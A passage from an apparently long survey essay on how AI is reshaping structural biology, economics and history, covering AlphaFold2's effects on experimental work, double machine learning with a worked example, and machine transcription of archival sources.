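The score covers only part of what structural biologists want to know. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, list three questions: what shape a protein folds into, how it moves, and how it binds to other molecules. Only the first can be stated cleanly as a computational problem. It is now nearly solved for single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the 2024 contestants missed none of the folds but struggled with proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain. For the 2026 round, CASP planned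 to include molecules that take several shapes and predictions that use sparse experimental data. The contest is therefore moving toward harder-to-score questions that biologists already had.

### What biologists still do by experiment

Biologists usually choose a protein because of a question about a disease, a drug or a process in the cell. They must then copy its gene, get living cells to produce the protein, and purify it before examining it with X-rays or an electron microscope. Most attempts fail. Mohnen and Gans mention a large American programme designed for efficiency that still deposited structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen targets.

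Predictions don't remove the need for this work. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug researcher may need its shape with a particular molecule attached.

Predictions do make some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and researchers need both to reconstruct the protein. Most solve this by using the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess. Before 2021, somebody had to have solved a similar protein by experiment. By early 2024, AlphaFold2 had supplied the first guess for more than half of the proteins without a close solved relative, and for about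 10% of the others. (These figures cover X-ray structures whose authors used this technique and reported a starting model.)

Hill and Stein also describe a prediction that suggested a mechanism. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilization, but not how Bouncer recognizes sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, which led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognizes Bouncer. The team then confirmed this with experiments. AlphaFold2 gave them a new source of hypotheses, but the question and the experiments that answered it were ordinary biology.

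### Output since 2021

Hill and Stein found no decline in deposits of experimental structures from 2017 to early 2024, which suggests that predictions haven't replaced experiments. They counted 61,638 deposits, excluding duplicates and structures from the Covid-19 virus. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so biologists weren't just clearing a backlog. Papers reporting new structures also continued to appear in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* at about the same rate.

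A steady count can't show what would have happened without AlphaFold2, so other studies use comparison groups. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists. The structural biologists published no more than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations and they moved away from their earlier lines of research. The citation gap between more-cited and less-cited researchers widened. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities. These findings could both be true if the most-cited researchers at those universities gained the most.

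Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold2 group submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, but published only 2.5% more papers. Submission rates rose less among researchers who built on other recent advances, so the whole difference is less likely to come from ambitious laboratories adopting whatever is new. But the study can't rule out that AlphaFold2 adopters had more money or different plans, and the flat total that Hill and Stein found suggests that some of the difference reflects who adopted AlphaFold2.

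Mohnen and Gans compared proteins rather than people. For about 530,000 proteins, they calculated the share of each chain that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. After AlphaFold2's release, structure deposits rose by an estimated 41% for a protein with full coverage relative to one with none. The total number of deposits could still have stayed flat. Suppose biologists deposited 500 structures a year of well-predicted proteins and 500 of poorly predicted ones, then switched to 585 and 415. Deposits in the first group would rise 41% relative to the second, even though biologists did no more experiments than before.

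But such a switch should raise the average confidence score of the proteins that biologists deposit, and Hill and Stein found that the average fell by about a point. Mohnen and Gans adjusted for other differences between proteins, such as how much biologists already knew about them, so their estimate needn't match the raw average. Few proteins have coverage near zero, though, so the 41% figure relies partly on extrapolation.

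### Familiar proteins or new ones

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Mohnen and Gans think AlphaFold2 has similarly drawn biologists toward proteins they already understand. They found no increase in structures of previously unsolved proteins, but a 64% rise in further structures of proteins already in the archive. The changes differed by type of structure.

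| Type of structure | Change for a fully covered protein |
|---|---|
| A new shape of a protein | +41% |
| A protein bound to a biologically relevant small molecule | +22% |
| The first structure in a family of similar sequences | −49% |
| A structurally new fold | −62% |

The first two rows describe work on movement and binding, where AlphaFold2 provides the least information, so biologists seem to be using it to reach questions that its predictions can't settle. The last two rows could matter for future AI because today's experiments will be used to train later models, which may learn less about unfamiliar proteins if biologists solve fewer of their structures.

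Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached the opposite conclusion. They counted a structure as novel if biologists hadn't already solved a protein with a similar sequence. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. Three and a half more years of decline would have lowered it by about 4.2 points, so nearly all of that gap comes from the share holding steady rather than rising. It might have levelled off without AlphaFold2, since it couldn't have kept falling forever.

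Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among papers that cite AlphaFold2 and among proteins it predicts well, which supports their interpretation. However, biologists who study a protein with no solved relative have the most use for a prediction, so they would tend to cite AlphaFold2 even if they had chosen the protein for other reasons. Mohnen and Gans guard better against field-wide trends because they compare proteins within the same years. Their results make it doubtful that AlphaFold2 has led structural biologists to solve more unfamiliar proteins, though it clearly makes those proteins easier to solve.

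The evidence of broadening is stronger among biologists who use protein structures but don't determine them experimentally. Hill and Stein followed papers on 546,646 proteins, about 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. AlphaFold2's predictions added much more information about the other proteins, and research on those rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the proteins that already had structures.

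That increase is only relative. The published coefficients imply that the recorded number of papers fell in both groups after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 23% to 29% for the rest. The numbers probably fell because expert curators choose which papers enter the database and take time to catch up. The result therefore depends on the curators being equally far behind on both groups. Only about 2% of protein papers in 2024 cited any of AlphaFold's three main papers, which is odd because the relative increase had reached 35% to 40% by then. Either most users don't credit AlphaFold2 or something else contributed to the increase.

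Sun and colleagues found a similar shift with different data. By 2025, the share of papers about genes without a solved structure had risen by about five percentage points among papers that use structural information, relative to those that don't. The shift is probably real, because two methods with different weaknesses gave similar results.

Hill and Stein found no matching increase in early drug tests on the newly predicted proteins. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so drug researchers could have responded as strongly as other biologists. Knowing a protein's shape is also rarely enough to start a drug project, because researchers first need evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease.

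### The precedent of bioinformatics

If AlphaFold2 were making structural biology more like computer science, one might expect more computer scientists to work in it. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, compared 692 structural biologists who published work using AlphaFold with 2,822 who didn't. The average number of computer scientists among each biologist's collaborators rose from 0.006 to 0.088 for adopters and from 0.009 to 0.025 for the others. Compared with the others, adopters gained roughly one extra computer scientist for every 15 biologists. This effect shrank between 2022 and 2024, as easier versions of the software appeared. The study may somewhat understate the effect, because biologists who used AlphaFold without naming it in a title, abstract or keyword could end up in the comparison group.

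In the same data, biologists in both groups already had about 2.5 collaborators each who had published at least two computer science papers, which explains why adopters needed so little help. Nearly all of these collaborators worked mainly outside computer science. Biology had been building up its own computing skills for decades, largely through bioinformatics.

Bioinformatics developed in the 1980s and 1990s, when biologists had more DNA and protein sequences than they could compare by hand. BLAST, a program from 1990, searches a database for sequences similar to a given one. Biologists of all kinds now run it from a web page, and few of them could explain its algorithm. Although biology absorbed the tools of bioinformatics, developing new methods remained a specialty, with its own journals, conferences, degrees and professional society.

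AlphaFold's users may be dividing in the same way. *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures* compares papers that cite the original AlphaFold2 article with papers that cite the database of predictions. ATTRACT's *Compute impact* describes a matched sample of 659 papers of each kind. Papers citing only the database were more often about drug discovery and disease, while those citing only the article were more often about algorithms and methods. The sample is unusual, though, because the database's hosts ask users to cite both.

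Laboratories that develop prediction methods have moved closer to computer science. Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* examines academic groups that took part in CASP. After AlphaFold's success in 2018, groups led by specialists grew and hired more computer scientists, while groups led by generalists shrank. The review chapter by Agrawal and colleagues describes the new staff as biologists hired to check predictions, but the summaries by Cavalli and by Hill and Stein identify them as computer scientists. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI increases demand for a field's traditional skills.

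### Protein language models and cell images

Protein structure is unusual in having one dominant model, so other parts of biology may be changing differently. Protein language models, for example, learn from sequences alone. During training, they predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence, much as a language model can fill in missing words. Researchers can then use the models to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein.

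Computer scientists and computational biologists are building such models faster than laboratories adopt them. In data from Trišović and colleagues, biological models make up 15% of the 1,942 foundation models released by 2024, but only 6% of scientists' uses of foundation models. Scientists take time to adopt new models, so the gap may narrow. But biologists rely heavily on one model. AlphaFold2 accounts for 41% of their uses, and a version for protein complexes accounts for another 4%.

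The image network ResNet is the next most popular model in biology, with 7%. Biologists have to retrain it on their own microscope images before it can distinguish, for example, dividing cells from dying ones. Retraining a model is much closer to a computer scientist's daily work than looking up a predicted structure.

This difference doesn't show in biologists' low overall customization rate of 28%. If biologists customize the two AlphaFold models in only one in ten uses, they customize all other models about 43% of the time, much the same as computer scientists do. Biologists who work with cell images or other data of their own may therefore do as much machine learning as computer scientists who use the same kinds of model, while those who study protein structures mostly use finished models without changing them.

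AI may also be changing how biologists write. The University of Rhode Island's *URI Researcher Examines How AI Is Changing the Language of Science* describes computational biologist Nic Fisk's analysis of more than 20 million biomedical abstracts. From about 2016, authors increasingly credited findings to a model or method instead of to themselves. Fisk links this to machine learning, but "model" can also mean a statistical equation or a laboratory mouse, so the trend is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of model account for it.

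### Biology's measured shift

The embedding study by Duede and colleagues, which covers 1985 to 2023, found that biology moved toward computer science. AlphaFold2 can explain little of this movement because biologists could use it only in the last two and a half of those years. Gene sequencing and bioinformatics are more likely causes. Computer scientists may also have contributed by mentioning mutations and binding sites in their abstracts about protein language models.

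Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* argues that biologists' combined use of AlphaFold2 and experiments conflicts with the view that AI and the rest of a field, like oil and water, don't mix. But that view is based on abstracts, which often leave out AI methods. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that over 3 million researchers have used the AlphaFold database, yet going by Trišović and colleagues' figures, AlphaFold2 plays a substantial part in only about 1% of biology papers. A crystallographer who uses a prediction as a first guess may mention it only in the methods section, so her paper counts as ordinary biology. As more biologists use AI this way, the abstracts that still mention it will increasingly come from papers about AI methods. Those abstracts could then become less like other biology abstracts even as AI becomes a normal part of laboratory work.

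## Economics: machine learning inside causal analysis

In the protein-folding contest, assessors could compare every prediction with a structure that experimentalists had already solved. Economists who study how a job-training scheme affects earnings can't check their estimates this way, because nobody can observe what one person earned in the same year both with and without the training. They can score a model's predictions of earnings on people it hasn't seen, but those scores don't measure the effect of the training. Machine-learning researchers mostly judge models by such scores, while much of empirical economics is about causal effects.

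### Prediction and causes

Suppose that people with poor job prospects are more likely than others to sign up for a training scheme. A model could then accurately predict low earnings from enrolment, even if the scheme raises the earnings of everyone who takes part. A bank could use that prediction to decide whom to lend to, but a minister using it to decide whether to expand the scheme would wrongly conclude that the scheme lowers earnings.

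This difference is close to, but not the same as, Leo Breiman's distinction between two cultures of data analysts, those who want interpretable models and those who want accurate predictions. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought their attachment to it had led them to questionable conclusions. Most economists belonged to it too. But a regression with readable coefficients can misestimate the effect of training as badly as a neural network can if the people who enrol differ from those who don't. Economists therefore put much of their effort into research design, for example by finding a training scheme that allocated places by lottery.

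Mullainathan and Spiess argued in 2017 that machine learning solves a different problem from the one economists usually have, so economists should look for tasks that call for prediction. They also warned that free software makes it easy to apply the algorithms naively. One naive use is to read the variables in a prediction model as a list of causes. If floor area and number of rooms rise together, an algorithm that predicts house prices may keep either one and drop the other, with about equally good predictions. If it drops the number of rooms, a reader could wrongly conclude that rooms don't matter.

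Prediction algorithms also introduce some bias to make their predictions more stable. Susan Athey and Guido Imbens explained in *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) that an estimate built from such predictions may not be centred on the quantity the economist wants, which makes the usual margins of error unreliable. Their later survey, *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019), recommends a range of standard algorithms but singles out newer methods that combine machine learning with econometrics. They wrote that these methods typically do better than either off-the-shelf machine learning or traditional econometrics on problems such as estimating a treatment's average effect or consumers' response to a price change.

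### Double machine learning

The best-known of these combinations is double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). In its simplest form, the economist assumes that

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + \varepsilon$$

where Y is a person's earnings, D is 1 for people who took the training and 0 for the rest, X stands for background characteristics, and ε for everything else. The economist wants θ, the effect of the training. The function g may be very complicated, and nobody is interested in it for its own sake.

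The economist first trains an algorithm to predict earnings from background alone, and a second one to predict the chance that a person takes the training. Call these predictions ℓ(X) and m(X). Subtracting each from the actual value leaves two remainders, and θ is the slope from regressing the first remainder on the second:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i (D_i - m(X_i))\,(Y_i - \ell(X_i))}{\sum_i (D_i - m(X_i))^2}$$

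In an example with ten people, five have poor prospects and five have good ones. Four of those with poor prospects took the training, but only one of those with good prospects did, so the two groups' predicted chances of taking it are 0.8 and 0.2. Earnings are in thousands of dollars.

| Group | People | Earnings | Predicted earnings | Earnings remainder | Training remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
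| Poor prospects, trained | 4 | 18 | 17.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Poor prospects, untrained | 1 | 16 | 17.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Good prospects, trained | 1 | 32 | 30.4 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Good prospects, untrained | 4 | 30 | 30.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Every earnings remainder is twice the matching training remainder, so the formula gives 3.2 / 1.6 = 2, meaning that training raises earnings by 2,000 dollars a year. A simple comparison of averages would instead show a loss of 6,400 dollars, because the trained people earn 20,800 dollars on average and the untrained 27,200. With only two groups, an economist could avoid this error by comparing trained and untrained people within each group. The method is useful when there are hundreds of background characteristics and hardly any two people share them all.

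The double method predicts who takes the training as well as what they earn because algorithms make mistakes, and often pull their predictions toward the average. Suppose an economist skips the second prediction and only subtracts an estimate of what each person would have earned untrained, which is 1,000 dollars too high for people with poor prospects and 1,000 too low for the others. The training then appears to raise earnings by only 800 dollars instead of the true 2,000. With earnings errors of the same size, and predicted chances of taking the training of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the double method gives about 1,660 dollars. If all the errors are halved, the simpler method's shortfall also halves, from 1,200 to 600 dollars, but the double method's falls to about a quarter, from 340 to under 90. This is because the double method's bias depends on products of two prediction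 errors, which shrink much faster than the errors themselves.

Flexible algorithms can also memorize their training data. If an algorithm was trained on a person's actual earnings, its prediction may include part of their luck that year, which is then missing from the remainder. In the extreme case, the algorithm memorizes everyone and all the remainders are zero, leaving nothing to compare. Economists avoid this by splitting the sample into, say, five parts, training the algorithms on four and predicting the fifth, and repeating this until every person has a prediction from algorithms that were not trained on their data. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, call this cross-fitting and show how to use it to estimate average effects, both for everyone and for the people who received the treatment.

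### Why this favours retention

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) calls the two predictions nuisance functions, meaning that the economist needs them but isn't primarily interested in them. In computer science, a more accurate prediction would often be the result of the paper, but here the economist can replace a random forest with a neural network without changing the question, the formula or how colleagues judge the answer.

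Working with remainders wasn't new to economists either. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh showed in *Econometrica* in 1933 that regressing one remainder on another gives the same coefficient as a single linear regression with all the variables. The 2016 paper also credits earlier statistical theory and a literature called targeted learning, which grew up largely in biostatistics. Computer science contributed some of the algorithms that make the predictions.

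Double machine learning doesn't solve the hardest problem in causal analysis, which is that the data may leave out something important. If motivated people are more likely to enrol, and motivation isn't among the background characteristics, its influence stays in both remainders and the estimate will be too high, however good the algorithm is. Economists still have to persuade sceptical colleagues that nothing important is missing, much as they did before.

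Most applications address familiar economic questions. Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh (2018), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning of Causal and Structural Effects*, applied a related method to data from a job-training programme and to supermarket scanner data, which they used to estimate how demand responds to prices. A paper by Helal, Hiraki and Patrinos, announced in RePEc's *Report NEP-BIG-2026-04-27* (2026), compares ordinary regression with double machine learning for estimating the returns to education in the United States. Baiardi and Naghi reanalysed influential empirical studies with causal machine learning and concluded that it can make causal analysis more credible.

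Economists can also use related methods to decide where to use which treatment. A study of ticket inspections on PostAuto, the Swiss bus network, found that plainclothes inspectors worked better than uniformed ones. According to RePEc's *nep-big New Economics Papers* (2026), an algorithm that learns simple decision rules recommended plainclothes inspections in 83.3% of contexts. It recommended uniforms only on lines with a relatively large population and relatively few foreign residents. Economists have long tried to suit policies to local conditions, but few would have searched for the rule this way twenty years ago.

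### How common machine learning is in economics

*Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics* (Currie, Kleven and Zwiers, 2019) searched the full texts of 10,324 applied microeconomics working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The NBER series includes much of the leading American work. Machine learning was the most popular of the very new methods, but only 2.5% of papers mentioned it. Almost 25% mentioned difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a group that wasn't. The share that explicitly mentioned identification, the argument for interpreting an estimate as a causal effect, had risen from about 4% in 1980 to about 50%.

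That count is old, and it counts a mention in a footnote the same as a full analysis. Newer studies confirm that causal designs have kept spreading. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, found that by 2024, 63% of applied microeconomics papers mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method, compared with 47% in finance and 39% in macroeconomics and other fields. He also found that the methods econometric theorists study differ widely from those applied researchers use. Double machine learning comes from the theorists, so applied researchers may use it much less than its fame suggests.

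Economics is slow to adopt new methods. The Philadelphia Fed counted phrases in the titles and abstracts of 281,102 economics papers from 1985 to 2025. Phrases for empirical methods and data took an average of 10.4 years to climb from half their peak frequency to the peak, more than twice as long as phrases about policy. Papers with newer language received over twice as many citations as traditional ones, but were 50% less likely to have appeared in a top journal than other papers with similar citations. The study doesn't separate machine learning from other novelties. Still, a young economist who needs to publish in a top journal may have good reason to present a new algorithm as a refinement of an accepted design.

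Economists have taken up generative AI much faster. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, searched 24 series of working papers for statements disclosing the use of generative AI to produce the paper. The share of papers with one rose from 0.45% in the first half of 2023 to 21% in July–October 2026, and reached 18% at the NBER. The true share of users is probably higher, since disclosure is voluntary. About four in five of the statements that could be classified mention coding, data work, analysis or derivation, and most of the others mention only writing. These figures can't be added to the 2.5%, because an economist who discloses that a chatbot wrote the code for an ordinary regression counts in Fourie's figures but hasn't used machine learning as a method of analysis.

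Fourie compared papers by the same economist and found that those disclosing AI use credited more research assistants, even though assistants traditionally do the coding and data cleaning that AI might take over. These papers named 0.55 more assistants, against an average of 0.83 on the others, and were about five pages longer, mostly because of longer appendices. He suggests that economists take on bigger projects when analysis becomes easier. Teams that keep careful records might simply report both their software and their assistants more fully, but papers that disclosed AI only for writing credited no extra assistants, which counts against that explanation. The estimates depend heavily on a few series, however, and a name in the acknowledgements doesn't show how many hours somebody worked.

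### Economists who study AI

Many economics papers about AI cover its effects on wages, firms or growth, and may use only standard regressions. The Philadelphia Fed, for example, lists AI's potential impact among the policy topics of the 2020s, next to supply-chain disruptions. Counting such papers as adoption of AI methods would make economics look closer to computer science than it is.

In Fourie's data, 19.3% of the papers that disclosed AI use mentioned AI in the title or abstract, compared with 2.5% of those that didn't. That means roughly a third of the papers about AI disclosed using it, but only about one in twenty of the rest did. Economists who study AI seem much more likely to use it, or at least to say so, but most of the disclosed use is in papers on other subjects.

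In *Are Economists Open to AI?*, Wang and Ge (2026) analysed 1.25 million posts from Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum, and found that economists had become more open to AI and more curious about it, with a notable shift around 2018. They identified posts about AI by comparing each post's embedding with those of AI-related publications in leading economics and finance journals. Those publications include studies of AI's effects on jobs as well as of its use in research, so an enthusiastic post could be about either. The forum's users may also differ from the rest of the profession.

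The same doubt applies to *Oil & Water?*, whose embeddings placed economics' AI papers closer to computer science over time. Computer scientists now also write about AI's effects on work, so an economist's abstract on that subject could be close to theirs even if the economist had never trained a model.

### Language models as coders and as subjects

Economists increasingly use language models to turn text into data, for example by labelling thousands of central bank speeches as favouring higher or lower interest rates. In an abstract on RePEc, Andreas Ferrara notes that the models give researchers access to data sources that used to require strong data-science skills.

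Economists care about how errors in the labels affect an estimate. Suppose half of the speeches favour higher rates and the model mislabels a random 10% of each kind. Then 10% of the speeches in each labelled group belong in the other, and any difference in how markets react to the two kinds will look 20% smaller than it is. A computer scientist might consider 90% accuracy a good result, but an economist would want to correct the estimate, perhaps by having people label a random sample. If the errors are related to the market's reaction, they could make the difference look either larger or smaller than it is. The NBER devoted its 2026 methods lectures to such problems. The lecturers, Dell and Rambachan, covered both the use of language models for measurement and the new econometric theory needed for the resulting data in *Estimation and Inference with AI-Generated Data* (2026).

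Fourie's own study illustrates the difficulty. He used language models to identify the AI statements and classify them, including by whether authors said that people had checked the AI's output. First-pass and final labels for such protective wording agreed in 1,049 of 1,167 cases, but no human had validated them. This agreement doesn't establish that the labels were accurate, because language models can make the same mistakes.

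A more radical use is to put language models in the place of people. In 2023 the economist John Horton gave models scenarios from classic experiments, including one about whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and compared their answers with those of human subjects. Simulated subjects cost almost nothing, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions of an experiment before paying anyone to take part. But the models' training data probably include the famous experiments and their results, so a model may repeat a finding without behaving like the people in the original study. Using simulated subjects for pilot studies doesn't change economists' standards of evidence. Accepting their answers as evidence about people would be a much larger change, because the output of a fitted model would then replace the observations that economists use to test models.

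*AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes three areas of research: the use of AI in behavioural research, the use of behavioural science to study and design AI, and how the world will change as people and AI interact. In the second area, economists' experiments are a tool for AI research, so methods pass from economics to AI as well as from AI to economics.

### Hypotheses from photographs

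Economists have formal rules for testing a hypothesis but hardly any for finding one. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) tried to supply a procedure in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, using judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict these decisions from only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation. If the best available model explained 10% of the variation in decisions, the face alone would account for up to 5%.

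An algorithm that predicts from pixels doesn't show which features its predictions depend on. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore generated faces for which the algorithm predicted different decisions, and asked people to describe what had changed. The descriptions suggested that judges respond to whether a defendant looks "well-groomed" or "heavy-faced", neither of which earlier research had considered. The researchers think the same procedure would work on satellite images, phone records or company filings.

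In this approach, prediction comes before the economist's question, whereas in double machine learning the question comes first. This could draw economists toward problems with large sets of images or text, as Hao and colleagues found in the natural sciences. The result is still a claim in ordinary words, which economists can and should test by their usual methods. Judges who appear to favor well-groomed defendants, for example, might be responding to a steady home or a better-prepared lawyer, which those defendants may also have.

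### A reorganized science

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, expect algorithms to "reorganize" science rather than just contribute to it. They compare AI with electricity. Factories that swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little until their owners realized they no longer had to arrange their machines around a steam engine. They argue that the equivalent for science would be to formalize work that researchers now do by intuition, such as looking for cases where a theory fails.

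Their main example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory assumes that people weight the value u of each prize by its probability. If u of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 0.11u($1 million) is greater than 0.10u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

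In 1953, Maurice Allais devised by hand a set of choices in which people tend to violate expected utility theory. Mullainathan and Rambachan trained a model on data about risky choices, then searched for small sets of choices where its predictions contradicted the theory. They rediscovered the Allais paradox and found anomalies new to the literature. People offered the new choices, with real money at stake, violated the theory about as often as in the classic cases. Searching for inputs on which two models disagree is a computer science technique, but economists had valued this kind of counterexample for seventy years.

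A stronger pull toward computer science comes from the use of algorithms to grade theories. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that machine learning now predicts bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models do. Fudenberg and colleagues turned such comparisons into a measure called completeness:

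$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{error of the best algorithm}}$$

If the naive guess has an error of 10, the theory 4 and the algorithm 2, the theory is 75% complete. Mullainathan and Rambachan report that some theories explain over 90% of the predictable variation in a given setting, while others explain very little. They conclude that economics is a "patchwork" science, like chemistry, medicine and psychology, in which researchers choose among inconsistent theories depending on the problem.

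Completeness works much like a benchmark, and a field that promoted people for raising it would have adopted one of computer science's standards. Completeness also favours settings with many repeated choices, such as laboratory gambles, over financial crises. A theory with a low score can still be a better guide to an untried policy than an algorithm, which has no data on how people would respond to it. Mullainathan and Rambachan point out that algorithms often beat experts at prediction, and ask why economists' intuitions about which mechanisms matter should be any better. Part of the answer may be that those intuitions concern what would happen if something changed, which records of past behaviour don't settle.

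They acknowledge that they draw mostly on their own research, and Agrawal and colleagues call the chapter "a manifesto of sorts" in a comment on it. Mullainathan (2025), in *Economics in the Age of Algorithms*, likewise writes that algorithms *should* transform economics itself. This is a recommendation to other economists, and the counts of methods suggest that they still mostly use difference-in-differences.

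## History: reading and searching sources by machine

Economists already worked with statistics and code when they began using machine learning. Few historians can program, and historians who use AI often use it at an earlier stage of research than economists do, to turn their sources into searchable text.

### Transcription

Older optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies text one character at a time and works poorly on handwriting, smudges and tables. Deep learning improved on this. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), a paper on processing archival documents, names Transkribus, a platform from an EU-funded project, as one of the most widely adopted tools in the humanities. Newer vision-language models also use context. In *Bottlenecks, Side Quests, and the Calculus of Historical Research*, Blevins (2026) describes an 1882 table of mail delivery times in which OCR might read Montpelier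 as "lontpeller". A vision-language model can work out the name because the entry is listed under Vermont.

Machine transcription is also very cheap. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, digitized two editions of a register of American physicians, with about 290,000 entries in all. One machine workflow cost about €0.03 a page, compared with €14.70 for manual transcription. The machine price covers processing charges but not the time spent setting up the software and checking the results.

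Historians can therefore use sources that were previously too large. The University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain's vast historic shipping trade* (2026) describes a project on port books, in which officials recorded ships and cargoes from 1565 onwards. The team scanned about 100,000 pages and trained software on the officials' handwriting and changing spelling, though people still had to check the output. The database covers hundreds of thousands of voyages and shows that Britain traded more with Europe than with its colonies, a comparison that interested historians of the British Empire long before they had the software.

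Transcription accuracy depends heavily on the source. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) tested existing models on medieval court records, and even the best got 60% of the words wrong. A model trained on the records themselves, with some help from word statistics, got 18% wrong, and correction by the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro cut this to 12%. In *When Simpler Is Better* (2026), a small model trained on medieval Latin made fewer errors than much larger general models, which often failed on scribes' abbreviations. But the model with the fewest errors didn't lead to the best translations, because the test penalized models for writing abbreviations out in full, which helps a translator most.

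An average error rate also doesn't show which words are wrong. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes an assistant for exploring civil rights archives, reports that language models transcribed handwritten documents fluently but were less reliable on the names of people, organizations and places, which historians often search for.

Omissions are even harder to notice. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of reading nineteenth-century prison registers from Havana with an AI model. The model's typical error was to leave something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. If 100 of 1,000 prisoners died and the model skips 30 of the lines recording their deaths, the death rate will seem to be 7% instead of 10%, and nothing in the transcript will look wrong.

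Sanjurjo's team has each page read twice, independently, and records a confidence level for every field of an entry. If each reading missed a random 10% of the marginal notes, both would miss only 1%. Two readings by similar models will miss more than that, because a faint note is easy for both to miss. The database also keeps the text on the page separate from people's inferences, and records which model produced each value and whether a person has checked it. Sanjurjo compares this to a footnote, which also shows readers where a claim comes from.

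### Cheap experiments and solvable problems

Blevins found the mail tables as a doctoral student but gave up on them because transcribing and mapping them would have taken weeks. In 2026, Gemini transcribed one table for him in a few minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.34, and an AI coding agent built an interactive map without him writing any code. He corrected 12 to 15 values in nearly 8,000 records, but he only spot-checked them, so there may be more errors. The map showed little that would surprise a historian. The agent described one statistical pattern it found as "particularly interesting", but Blevins, who knew the subject, disagreed.

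He concludes that judgment has replaced time and technical skill as the bottleneck. If he is right, historians can do computational work without training in computer science, but they are also more likely to produce statistics they can't evaluate.

AI might also draw historians toward questions with checkable answers. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, recommends giving the best models problems that experts have already identified, that have digitized sources and, above all, that have solutions somebody can prove or disprove. Ciphers fit this description well. The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that AI took hours to decode a message ordered by Napoleon that had been unsolved for more than 200 years. The decoded message gives historians a new source, but they still have to decide how it changes their account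 of the war.

### Ithaca: restoring and dating Greek inscriptions

Historians of ancient Greece face a harder reading problem, because many inscriptions on stone, pottery and metal have broken or worn away, and some have ended up far from where they were made. Epigraphers, who specialize in inscriptions, fill the gaps by looking for other texts with similar wording. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) presented Ithaca, a system that proposes restorations, places of origin and dates. The team included classicists and DeepMind computer scientists.

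The researchers started with a digital collection of 178,551 transcribed inscriptions, of which 78,608 were usable. They set aside about a tenth of the usable ones for the final test. During training they hid up to half of a text at random, and the network learned to predict the missing characters, assign each text to one of 84 regions and estimate its date.

Ithaca lists 20 possible restorations for a gap in a text, with their probabilities. For an Athenian decree with six letters missing, its first choice was the correct word, "alliance", and "assembly" was among the next. It dates a text by giving a probability for each of the 160 decades from 800 BC to AD 800. It also highlights the words that most influenced a prediction.

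To test the restorations, the team hid one to ten characters of legible text.

| Method | First choice correct | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| Historians with Ithaca's 20 suggestions | 71.7% | 18.3% |

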